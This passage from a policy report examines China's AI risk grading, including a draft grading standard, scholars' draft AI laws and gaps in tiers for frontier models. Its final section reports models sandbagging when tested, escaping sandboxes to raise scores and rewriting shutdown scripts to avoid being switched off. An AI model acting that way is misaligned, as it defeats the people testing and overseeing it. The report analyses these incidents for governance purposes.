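Carmakers will face the second kind of rule. Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) reports that in June 2026 MIIT opened a week of comments on a near-final mandatory standard for automated driving systems, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027. The draft sets technical requirements and describes how inspectors check them, including by examining the system's safety file and running confirmation tests. Regulators can list what a product as specific as a self-driving system must do, while the grading standard is for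 the thousands of applications that have no such list.

### Rare events

The draft standard adds probability, which the older matrices for networks and data leave out. This is useful for grading common failures. A hospital, for example, can count errors that happen every day.

Testing can't measure the rate of errors that almost never happen. If a system passes every test, a standard rule of thumb puts its highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of tests. Passing 1,000 tests, the minimum number of questions for a generative AI filing, therefore shows only that the system fails less than about once in 330 cases. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the hospital would need three million cases without an error. At 300 patients a day, that would take 27 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

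The likelihood of misuse is even harder to estimate, because misuse is deliberate. The chance that someone will use a model to plan an attack depends on who has access to it, what they want and what else they could use. Past cases are of little help in estimating that chance when the model's ability is new.

An assessor who can't estimate a probability may enter "rare". In the illustrative matrix, a rare large-scale disaster is a "considerable" risk, the same level as the advisory triage system. The rule that the highest level governs doesn't correct this, because the disaster never received a high level. "Rare" would also cover both an event expected every two years and one expected every 10,000 years.

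In the Central Party School paper *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025) argues that existing research treats AI too much like an ordinary social risk. Weng uses a "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for what could go wrong, and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy. A standard could adopt part of this by adding a rule that gives an application a high level if its worst credible result is bad enough, however improbable that result seems. This would cause more false alarms, since people can imagine a disaster for almost any system. The rule would need a strict test of what counts as credible.

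Some doubts about probability apply to any grade a company sets before launch. *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026) divides safety problems into three levels by whether anyone can settle them logically. At the first level, a developer can prove a system safe in advance. At the second, people can only discover afterwards that it is unsafe. At the third, even that discovery isn't guaranteed. The paper finds that AI risks have not yet reached the third level, but urges a shift from proving safety in advance to controlling systems while they run, for example through isolation, rollback, tiered permissions and human involvement. On this view, the grade set at the planning stage is a first guess, and its accuracy matters less than the takeover and shutdown measures in the general guide.

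### Scores in place of two ratings

Jia, Zhang and colleagues, whose scheme for grading types of language-model risk came up alongside the Framework, offer a more detailed way to reach a level. They criticise plain matrices of impact and probability as too simple for language models, and as lacking systematic indicators for either rating. Their alternative derives the two ratings from the five DREAD factors, each scored from 1 to 9: damage (Da), affected users (A), reproducibility (R), exploitability (E) and discoverability (Di). Jia and colleagues then calculate:

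- impact = 0.6 × Da + 0.4 × A
- probability = 0.4 × R + 0.4 × E + 0.2 × Di

The weights come from experts who compared the factors in pairs. A matrix turns the two results into high, medium or low risk.

Their worked example resembles the triage case. Researchers asked a search engine's AI chatbot ten questions about each of 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious harm or death. Jia and colleagues score this risk 9 for damage, 9 for affected users, 7 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability and 6 for discoverability. The exploitability score reflects that any patient can trigger the risk with an ordinary question. Impact is therefore 9 and probability is 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, which makes this a high risk.

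A result built from five scores is easier to check than a single word such as "occasional". A critic who thinks the result is too high has to say which score is wrong, and the score for damage is based on a study that anyone can repeat. Scoring guides like this would improve the draft standard.

But the numbers are still judgements, and the formula has a flaw. Jia and colleagues treat errors that users can't easily spot as especially dangerous, and say that such errors have low discoverability. In the formula, though, a low discoverability score reduces the probability and therefore the risk, so the most deceptive errors can get a better grade than the obvious ones.

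The five factors also don't cover whether a person checks the output, which matters most in the triage example. A wrong decision about a heart attack does the same damage in both versions, affects the same patients and is equally easy to reproduce. The advisory and automatic systems would therefore probably get the same result, unless the assessor lowered the damage score to allow for the doctor's check. The draft standard accounts for this difference twice, in the task type and in autonomy.

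The method also doesn't solve the problem of rare events. Jia and colleagues built their scheme on 523 real cases from 2021 to 2024. These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without trouble. The cases also end before models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Jia and colleagues deliberately exclude catastrophic risks from the three levels because, they say, these risks combine very low probability with very high impact and deep uncertainty, and need a separate assessment by experts in the field.

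### The pull towards low grades

A company can get a lower level under the draft's method in several ways. It can assume that doctors catch nearly every error. It can describe the task as decision support even if staff approve every suggestion without reading it. It can also leave a risk off the list, which works especially well when only the highest level counts.

China Briefing advises companies to learn the grading logic early and design products, their range of use and human oversight "around a target tier". Much of this would be good, because a developer that adds a doctor's approval to move from "major" to "considerable" has made the system safer, which a grading scheme should encourage. But a real check and a nominal one look the same on a form. A doctor who has ten seconds to review each suggestion formally provides human oversight, but may stop very few errors.

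For now, companies have little incentive to grade their applications too low, because little depends on the grade. That incentive would grow with every duty regulators attach to it. Records can also hurt companies that grade honestly, since an inspector who finds a high grade on file can see that management knew about the danger.

Outside checks could limit this. The general guide is intended as a reference for regulators and third-party testers, so an outside assessor could ask a hospital how often its doctors overrule the system. If they almost never do, either the system is excellent or the doctors have stopped checking its suggestions. The assessor could find out which by inserting some wrong suggestions. This test would take a few days and would settle the number on which the whole grade depends.

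### One model, many applications

The general guide, following an international standard, defines an AI application as the use of an AI with particular functions in someone's setting to achieve an intended result. A foundation model, which people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, can form part of many applications. The draft standard grades the application, so the same model may be low risk in a recipe app, considerable risk in a hospital and major risk in a chemical plant.

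Each hospital needs a grade for its own system, but nobody combines the grades to assess the overall risk. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same model and an update makes it miss a certain kind of stroke. Each hospital has graded its system on the assumption that errors happen one at a time and that its doctors will catch most of them. The update would cause the same error in all 500 hospitals on the same day, a risk that appears on none of their forms. The developer could include this risk if it graded the product as one application across all its customers, rather than as 500 separate ones.

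A grade based on use can also miss the model's other abilities, such as finding security holes in software. If the recipe app lets users type anything, a careful assessor might list misuse of those abilities as a risk to cyber systems, but an assessor who thinks only about recipes would follow the same procedure and leave it out.

The maturity rule in the general guide also covers the companies behind an application. The guide counts organisations that create or adapt models as builders, so a hospital with a "major" application could need a model developer with high security maturity. A large developer would then have to meet the highest level any of its customers needs, much as cloud platforms do in the network scheme. But the rule measures how well the developer manages security, not what its model can do. It would have the least effect on models with downloadable weights, whose developers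 may never learn that a hospital is using them.

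## Tiers in proposals for a national AI law

A national AI law could give tiers the legal force that the Framework and the draft grading standard lack. The government has promised such a law on and off since 2023, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a draft. The public drafts come from scholars and define the top tier differently. One from 2024 includes large foundation models in that tier.

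### The official timetable

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the NPC Standing Committee. The 2025 agenda did not include the bill.

On 11 May 2026 both bodies published plans that covered the subject again, in vaguer terms. According to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee promised less, asking the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting and saying it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. The phrase "healthy development" could describe either a law that mainly promotes the industry or one that regulates it.

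On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses would proceed alongside it. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no unified AI law.

Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session without passing an AI law. It adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Bills usually go through three readings, so even a draft submitted in December 2026 would probably not become law until well into 2027. None of these announcements commits the government to putting tiers in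 the law.

Scholars' drafts sometimes feed into official bills, but they can also become outdated. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes an early draft law on personal information that a team wrote at a government office's request and finished in 2005. The project then stalled for years. By the time officials returned to the subject, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft survived into the 2021 statute, and drafts on AI may become outdated even faster.

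### A list of AI that needs a permit

The longest-running series of draft AI laws comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy. A team led by Zhou Hui, a specialist in internet law, published version 1.0 of its "model law" in August 2023. It would require a government permit for AI products and services on a "negative list", while providers of all others would only have to file (DigiChina's English text, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, 2023).

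A new national AI office would write the list and update it periodically. Under Article 23, it would consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It would also consider the potential harm to national security, the public interest, the rights of individuals and organisations, and economic order if the AI were "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized".

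The drafters took this wording almost unchanged from the Data Security Law, so it has the same gap and doesn't clearly cover an agent that deletes a company's files because it misunderstood an instruction. Capability isn't a criterion either, so the office could consider it only indirectly, for example because a more capable model would do more damage if misused.

The draft doesn't say what is on the list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, whose colleagues organised the translation, called it "hazy" on which capabilities count as high risk, and said the balance between safety and innovation would depend on the list's exact contents. Article 73 would require the office to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect, so legislators would probably have to vote on a licensing system without knowing what it covered.

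A company would need the permit before starting research and development or offering a product. No Chinese rule in force requires an AI licence that early. To apply, the company would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need qualified safety staff, an ethics review system, technical safeguards, an emergency plan and adequate funding.

An office could stop a dangerous model before training only by relying on information available in advance, such as the planned training compute. Article 23 doesn't mention any such information.

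The office would have 10 working days for a first check and then 45 days, extendable by 10, to decide. Under Article 29, permit holders would have to apply again if technical improvements, a new setting or a new group of users changed the AI's risks. Unlike the trigger in the network grading rules, this requirement plainly covers a more capable model in the same product. But the process would be slow enough that a developer that improved a listed model every two months, in ways that changed its risks, would have an application pending almost all the time.

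Developers and providers on the list would have further duties, including technical documentation, quality management and safety assessments. Providers would have to make sure that people could step in and take over an automated system at any time. Working without a permit could cost a company up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. (The penalty clause refers to Article 32, which is about requests for clarification. The drafters presumably meant Article 24, which contains the ban.)

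A separate article covers foundation models, whether or not they are on the list. Their developers would have to manage security risks, stop serving customers who seriously break the law, and publish a social responsibility report every year. They would also need an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. But version 1.0 neither defines "foundation model" nor sets a minimum size, so even a small company with a modest model could need a supervisory body.

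Providers of AI outside the list would file within 10 working days of launch, much as they do under the algorithm provisions. They would also audit their systems at least every two years.

### Lighter filing in later versions

Version 2.0, from 2024, narrowed the lower tier. Zhou Hui explained the change in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays by drafters of the two main proposals. AI on the negative list would still need a permit. Services outside it would have to file only once they reached "a certain" number of users, which Zhou didn't specify. Companies that only did research and development would not have to file.

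This would be more lenient on small public chatbots than the current rules are, because a user threshold would exempt many of them from filing or registration. The permit system, however, would add a much stricter tier at the top.

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, released by Zhou, Cao and colleagues in June 2025, keeps the negative list, with permits and a registry. It adds a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, and tax incentives for small companies. It also proposes regular checks on whether legal instruments still suit the technology, which would help because the negative list could soon be out of date.

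Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the CASS approach as centralised and precautionary, and contrast it with the "flexible, tiered system" of a rival proposal. All five appear to have helped write version 3.0, so they are unlikely to be biased against the approach. "Centralised" is fair, because a single office would write the list and issue and revoke permits. "Precautionary" is fair for the listed AI but less so for the rest, which versions 2.0 and 3.0 would regulate lightly.

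### Critical AI

The rival proposal from March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), replaces the list of permits with a category called "critical AI". The lead drafter, Zhang Linghan, is a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law. Five of the other six drafters also work at universities, and the sixth, Cheng Ying, works at a research institute under MIIT.

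Article 50 defines critical AI as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, a term from the Cybersecurity Law for essential systems such as power grids
- AI with a significant impact on personal interests such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models at "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use"
- other cases that laws or State Council regulations add

The first two items are about how AI is used. The third is the closest thing in these Chinese texts to a tier for frontier models, because it can apply to a model whatever its declared purpose. Parameters are the adjustable values a model learns in training, and their number is a rough measure of its size.

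The clause contains no figures, and it is unclear whether a model has to reach the required level on all three measures or only one. A very powerful model with a few hundred users, or a small model with a hundred million, would qualify only if one measure is enough. "Compute" could refer to training a model or to running it, the same ambiguity as in version 1.0 of TC260's Framework.

Zhang describes the clause differently. In her essay two months later, she wrote of foundation models that reach a certain level of *capability*. She apparently sees the draft's criteria of compute, parameters and users as proxies for what a model can do. A regulator who followed her explanation would test the model directly, but the draft doesn't provide for such testing when officials decide whether a model is critical.

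Article 77 comes closer to her explanation. It requires developers of 通用人工智能, which can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, to assess safety regularly on the basis of "risks and system capabilities" and report the results. They must also use "value alignment", which means training a system to behave in line with human values. The draft defines 通用人工智能 as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields. An ordinary chatbot arguably meets that definition already, so the article refers to capability but does not create an upper tier.

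### Who decides, and what follows

Article 61 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues grades AI by its importance and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest, or the rights of individuals and organisations. It resembles Article 23 of the CASS draft but usefully leaves out the wording about attacks, tampering and illegal use, so a grade could reflect harm from a system that works as its developer designed it.

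Under the draft, the ministries responsible for different industries would write the grading standards and adjust them as technology, industries and uses change. A national coordinating body would guide the rules for critical AI. This would work well enough for hospitals and power grids, which already have regulators, but the draft doesn't assign foundation models to any ministry. Cheng Ying, citing a British white paper that identified the same problem, recommends leaving room for a new coordinating institution.

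The state would identify critical AI and publish the results. The provider would have to register within seven working days of receiving notice. But developers have no general duty to report how much compute they have used or how many parameters a model has. Officials could learn about public chatbots from existing filings, but might not hear of a large model still in training.

Critical AI carries these main duties:

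- a dedicated security department and a named person in charge
- safeguards that the company plans, builds and operates together with the AI itself
- a security risk assessment at least once a year, with a report to the authorities
- disclosure of risks to users, and a way for people to supervise the system
- an emergency plan, which may include interrupting operation

Most of these duties closely resemble those of infrastructure operators under the Cybersecurity Law. They would improve a company's security management, but none sets a level of danger at which the company must not release a model. Article 49 requires licences only where another law or State Council regulation does.

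Liability may be the stronger incentive. If critical AI harms someone, the provider has to pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. For other AI, the provider is liable if it failed to meet its obligations under the law. Suppose a hospital's AI sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. The system would probably count as critical because lives depend on it, so the provider would have to show that it had tested and monitored the system properly. The patient's family, who can't see the test records, would not have to prove that the provider was at fault.

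Fines are the same for every tier. In serious cases they reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and regulators can also suspend the business.

### Research and open-source models

Article 95 exempts AI research and free, open-source AI from the whole law. Both exemptions could remove frontier models from the critical tier.

Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, explains in the 2024 essays that the law should cover development aimed at a product but not pure research. Otherwise, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and check data quality as companies do. Under his test, a company that trained a powerful model for experiments and never turned it into a product or service would be exempt. If it later sold the model, the law would cover the development work, but only after the model had been built.

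Han argues for exempting open-source AI from extra duties because developers can't effectively control what others do with a model they have given away, and the duties would damage an important part of the industry. He is right about the lack of control, but it is also a reason not to exempt them. If developers can't repair the copies they have given away, the last chance to reduce the danger is before release, when the exemption would already apply.

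The draft also doesn't define "free and open-source", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a developer that publishes a model's weights but keeps the training data secret, or a company that gives away a model but charges for access to a version on its own servers.

The two proposals would therefore treat the same products very differently:

| Imaginary product | CASS model law 1.0 | CASS model law 2.0 | Scholars' draft of 2024 |
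| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed chatbot on a very large model, 200 million users | Permit if listed, otherwise filing; foundation-model duties | Permit if listed, otherwise filing | Probably critical AI |
| Poetry app on a small model, 500 users | Filing | Probably no filing | Risk assessment before launch |
| Very capable model used only for a company's own research | Permit if listed; foundation-model duties | Permit if listed | Exempt |
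| Very large model, free and open source | Permit if listed, otherwise filing; foundation-model duties | Permit if listed, otherwise filing; lighter liability possible | Exempt |

The negative list could cover the dangerous cases in the last two rows, but only if the office added them. The 2024 scholars' draft names large models but exempts some of the most important ones.

### The drafts of 2026

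Scholars at Nanjing University and Zhejiang University also produced drafts in 2026. Zhejiang University's first version appeared around the end of September, after nearly six months of work and five rounds of revision. According to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the drafters cut it from 174 articles to 99. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that scholars it interviewed thought the draft addressed three common complaints from companies: duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms.

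The Zhejiang draft is based on a different idea of risk. The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia told Red Star News that AI risks may come from a mismatch between ability (能), intelligence (智) and the task (事). *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, makes the same argument at greater length. It opposes building a law around a list of risks, because such a list overlooks differences in AI's capability, setting and stage of development. It says the law should instead aim to match ability, intelligence and task to each other.

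On one reading, a mismatch describes an agent that can send payments but can't tell a real invoice from a forged one. Its ability to act exceeds its judgement, and it is unsuited to paying bills. A more intelligent agent with the same access might be safer, so a tier based on mismatch wouldn't simply rise with capability.

That approach makes sense for accidents, but it helps less with misuse. A model could be well suited to answering chemistry questions and still help someone plan a poisoning.

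Zhejiang's version 2.0, released on 7 November, concentrates on agents. 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, opens with everyday disputes. If an AI orders the wrong takeaway, does the user have to pay? Does asking an AI to transfer money authorise it to deal with other people on the user's behalf? If a platform blocks an AI working across several apps, does the user's consent give the AI a right to enter? These are mainly questions of private law, about who is bound and who pays, and a legislature could settle them without tiers.

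### Whether tiers belong in a statute

Scholars who want tiers in a statute cite problems with China's scattered AI rules. Wang Yi (2026), a legal scholar at CASS, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that these rules lack a common purpose, so they leave some areas unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang proposes a single AI law, with classified and graded regulation among its principles. The law's main purpose would be to build trust, because people and companies need to know what to expect before they rely on AI. The 2024 article on tiered governance that recommended borrowing from the EU AI Act also supports putting tiers in a statute.

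Zhou Hui writes that the existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy to cover everything or to use every regulatory tool, which is another argument for a national law. Licences are the clearest example, because under the Administrative Licensing Law a ministry can't create one by departmental rule. This helps explain why the CAC relies on filing.

The main objection, which Wang acknowledges, is that strict European tiers make compliance costly for small firms. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, recommend learning from the EU but warn that treating too many matters as security problems could hold back innovation. They would set clear minimum safety requirements and adjust controls to each setting. Cheng Ying adds that many small Chinese AI firms know little about the rules, so giving every company the same duties could favor large ones.

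Supporters reply that tiers let a law spare small firms. Zhang Linghan presents the critical AI tier as a way to concentrate duties on a few systems and relieve the rest. She also uses Premier Li Qiang's line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Cheng, too, wants the law to identify high-risk AI and important foundation models by their use, capability and number of users, and to ease the burden on everyone else.

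This reply works only if companies can tell which tier they are in. Zhou Hui doubts that they could under a general grading system. He argues that AI changes so fast that unclear grading standards would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. His negative list would give them a yes-or-no answer. But the office that writes the list would have to decide what goes on it, using criteria at least as vague as the ones he criticises. Companies would face less uncertainty once the list exists, but the office would have to deal with it when writing the list.

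The strongest case against permits rests on the idea that AI's risks are already familiar. Zhao Jingwu, who helped write the 2024 scholars' draft, and the computer scientist Zhou Ruijue complain in a joint essay that risk prevention has become the default approach in Chinese AI law, and argue that promoting innovation should come first. They say that AI's effects had not gone far beyond what legislators had imagined, even after systems such as Sora and Claude appeared. That view was reasonable in May 2024 but is much harder to defend now. TC260's latest Framework, for instance, cites reports of models tampering with their own shutdown scripts.

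A third group would wait before passing a unified law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS, told Legal Daily that China should continue with "small, fast and flexible" rules for particular problems, and pass a unified one when conditions are ripe. He argues that narrow rules have worked so far, and that AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. He also expects legislators to learn what to put in a national law from court cases and local experiments, which include the high-risk tiers in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

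Zhi's conditions are hard to meet, though. Legislators would first have to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well existing rules work. They may never understand how AI develops while developers keep producing new abilities. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), published in the Chinese prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报, calls this the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to regulate early on, when its risks are hard to foresee, but regulation has become very expensive by the time the risks are clear. The newspaper reports an early consensus among scholars that China can neither write one comprehensive law in a single step nor let the technology run unchecked.

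Zhi also partly agrees with the other side. He wants to raise the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years. That would give the existing threshold a stronger legal basis, but wouldn't necessarily add a tier above it.

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggested a middle course in the same interview, published in English in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). The law would specify which social values AI companies must respect, who decides each kind of question, and by what procedure. Such a law could let one body create a tier for dangerous models and require it to consult experts, without fixing a threshold that developers might soon make obsolete.

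Something like this seems the most likely outcome. Zheng Zhifeng, who also worked on the 2024 scholars' draft, expects the law to be broad rather than detailed and to leave many questions open. Zhang and colleagues already leave the size at which a foundation model counts as critical to later standards, and the CASS team leaves the whole list to an office that doesn't yet exist. The Data Security Law likewise left important data to later catalogues, some of which were years late. A deadline would reduce the risk of delay. Version 1.0 of the CASS draft sets one for its negative list, but Zhang and colleagues set none for their size threshold.

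## Whether any tier covers frontier models and catastrophic risk

No risk tier in force in China imposes duties on developers because their AI model has dangerous capabilities. TC260 describes such models in more detail each year, and the top level of its risk scale is broad enough to cover catastrophes. But no level requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, pause, or ask permission before training or releasing a model. Some Chinese researchers and developers have set their own limits, and regulators have informal ways to stop a model that worries them.

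### The dangers that officials name

TC260 has discussed AI escaping human control since version 1.0 of the Framework. It wrote in 2024 that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and could then compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the scenario in version 2.0 begins with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Version 2.0 also added a principle on preventing loss of control, which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival.

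Sheehan and Singer highlight Version 2.0's explicit warning that extremists could acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems that look up documents while they answer. TC260's countermeasure is to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. This only partly addresses the warning, because a system that looks up documents can find the same material after training.

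To address loss of control, TC260 suggested that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the coverage of these extreme risks one of the most important parts of the update because it brought existential risk into policy.

Version 3.0 describes more immediate dangers. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control the pace and direction of that process. It also cites industry reports of models that detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and of others that broke out of isolated environments and into real systems to raise their scores. A separate passage covers agents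 that decide on their own to attack a computer system to help them finish a legitimate task.

Some of this had already happened with a Chinese model. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at the British AI Security Institute.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. It adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It expresses doubt that the leadership has in mind the technical problem of AI that pursues the wrong goals.

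In September the CAC named loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Days later the CAC's journal published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. But the first of Chen's six AI risks was the threat to political, institutional and ideological security.

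Official attention to AI-related weapons risks is also uneven. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from AI and dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the white paper's passages on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention AI risks. It suggests the drafters may have included the passage on chemicals simply to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had co-hosted.

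### Whether a named danger gets a level

A catastrophe would presumably belong at the Framework's top level, "extremely serious risk", but much smaller accidents may belong there too. In China's accident regulation, the top grade starts at 30 deaths. If the AI scale works similarly, an automated factory system that kills 40 workers would be at the same level as a model that helps someone start a pandemic. A regulator that wanted special rules for the pandemic case would need another tier.

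Grading can also push catastrophic risks down the scale. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, published a way of setting priorities in November 2025. It considers how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI summarises the results:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
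| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

CAICT therefore ranks a chatbot that leaks information above the loss of control over AI. This ranking is defensible for deciding what to work on first, and CAICT says that loss of control needs long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking would work badly for assigning duties, because the strictest rules would apply only once loss of control was likely. The likelihood rating may also be out of date already, because ten months after CAICT's report, TC260 was citing cases of models breaking into real systems.

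The other way to get a high grade under the Framework is through "level of intelligence", one of its three grading factors. This factor is a poor measure of dangerous capability, as two Chinese models show.

The first is DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that it beats human baselines on some biology benchmarks and can help users find and exploit security holes. It can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, and it has limited ability to copy or improve itself. An assessor who takes "intelligence" to mean autonomy would give this model a middling score and could miss its biology capabilities.

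The other model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), is nearly as good at hacking as American AI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its general knowledge is less impressive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it correctly answered 42.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, behind older Grok and Claude Opus models. Averaging these abilities into one level of intelligence would hide the model's skill at hacking, which matters most to someone who wants to attack a power company.

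Neither reading of "intelligence" covers a model's tendency to resist control. In Concordia AI's tests without guardrails, the DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. A more intelligent model might do this less often.

Even if an assessor gave a model the top level, neither the Framework nor the draft grading standard would impose a duty on its developer. The filing tests for generative AI check whether answers are acceptable, so a model able to break into a hospital's network could still pass them.

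TC260 has separate guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says they only briefly mention frontier risks. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency protocols under which countries could suspend risky experiments and halt model deployment. However, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions didn't discuss AI safety.

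Only the scholars' draft laws contain a permit that could apply before training or a tier that names large foundation models. Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS drafts, has since proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Concordia AI reports that he had superintelligent systems in mind, and that he acknowledges China's legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

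### One model at four stages

A hypothetical example shows the gap. Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a general-purpose model that turns out to be able to break into corporate networks unaided and guide a biology student through difficult work with viruses. The company first lets its own engineers use the model, then publishes the weights, and finally opens a public chatbot.

During training, the company doesn't have to tell any AI regulator about the project. The data rules apply to its training data, but the generative AI measures don't apply yet.

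The trial measures on AI ethics come closest to regulating training itself. Their category for highly autonomous systems covers only those used in safety-sensitive settings, and a general-purpose model in training has no setting yet. The project could well fit the category for models that can guide social consciousness, since the company plans a chatbot for millions of people. The model would then get its strictest review because of its influence on public opinion, and the outside experts might never ask about hacking or viruses.

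When the company's engineers start using the model, it remains exempt from the generative AI measures, though ordinary duties on network security and personal information still apply. The risk of losing control of the model could be highest at this stage, because engineers may let it run for days with access to the company's code and computers.

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and that developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines cover a relevant risk, but nothing in that account suggests that stricter duties apply to more capable agents.

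Next the company publishes the weights. No AI rule clearly requires it to file first, and a criminal who downloads the weights won't file either. TC260 warned in version 2.0 that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Such an assessment would also miss the danger of the Hangzhou model, which comes from how well the model works rather than from a flaw.

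The rules seem most likely to change for open-weight models. In July 2026 policy analysts warned that regulation might soon change because Chinese open models were closing the gap with the frontier (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Version 3.0 of the Framework then called for stronger management of open-source safety, according to an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). By late October China also had new export controls on AI. These could in principle restrict what a company gives to foreigners, but Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight".

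The main AI regime applies only when the company opens its chatbot to the public. Because the service has public-opinion capacity, the company must carry out a security assessment and complete filing. It must also label generated content. Officials might ask about cyberattacks, but no published rule requires them to or specifies which result would lead them to refuse the filing.

| Stage | Binding rules that apply | Effect of dangerous capability on the duties |
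| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Data rules for the training set; ethics review | None, unless the project fits a category for expert review |
| Internal use | Network security, data and personal information law | None |
| Open-weight release | No clear filing duty for the publisher; export controls where they apply | No published threshold in the AI rules |
| Public chatbot | Security assessment, filing and labelling | None in the published criteria |

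The order of the stages makes the gap worse. In this example, the CAC isn't certain to see the model until the fourth stage, after people around the world have downloaded the weights. It could refuse the filing and keep the chatbot from opening to the public, but it couldn't withdraw the copies. If the company chose to open the chatbot first, the CAC would have a chance to object before the weights were released, but it still wouldn't be required to look for the relevant abilities.

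### Thresholds without legal force

Some Chinese organisations have set the kind of limit that the official tiers lack. In 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released a risk management framework for frontier AI. It covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

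Each area has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning and the red line marks a risk that nobody should tolerate. They divide models into three zones:

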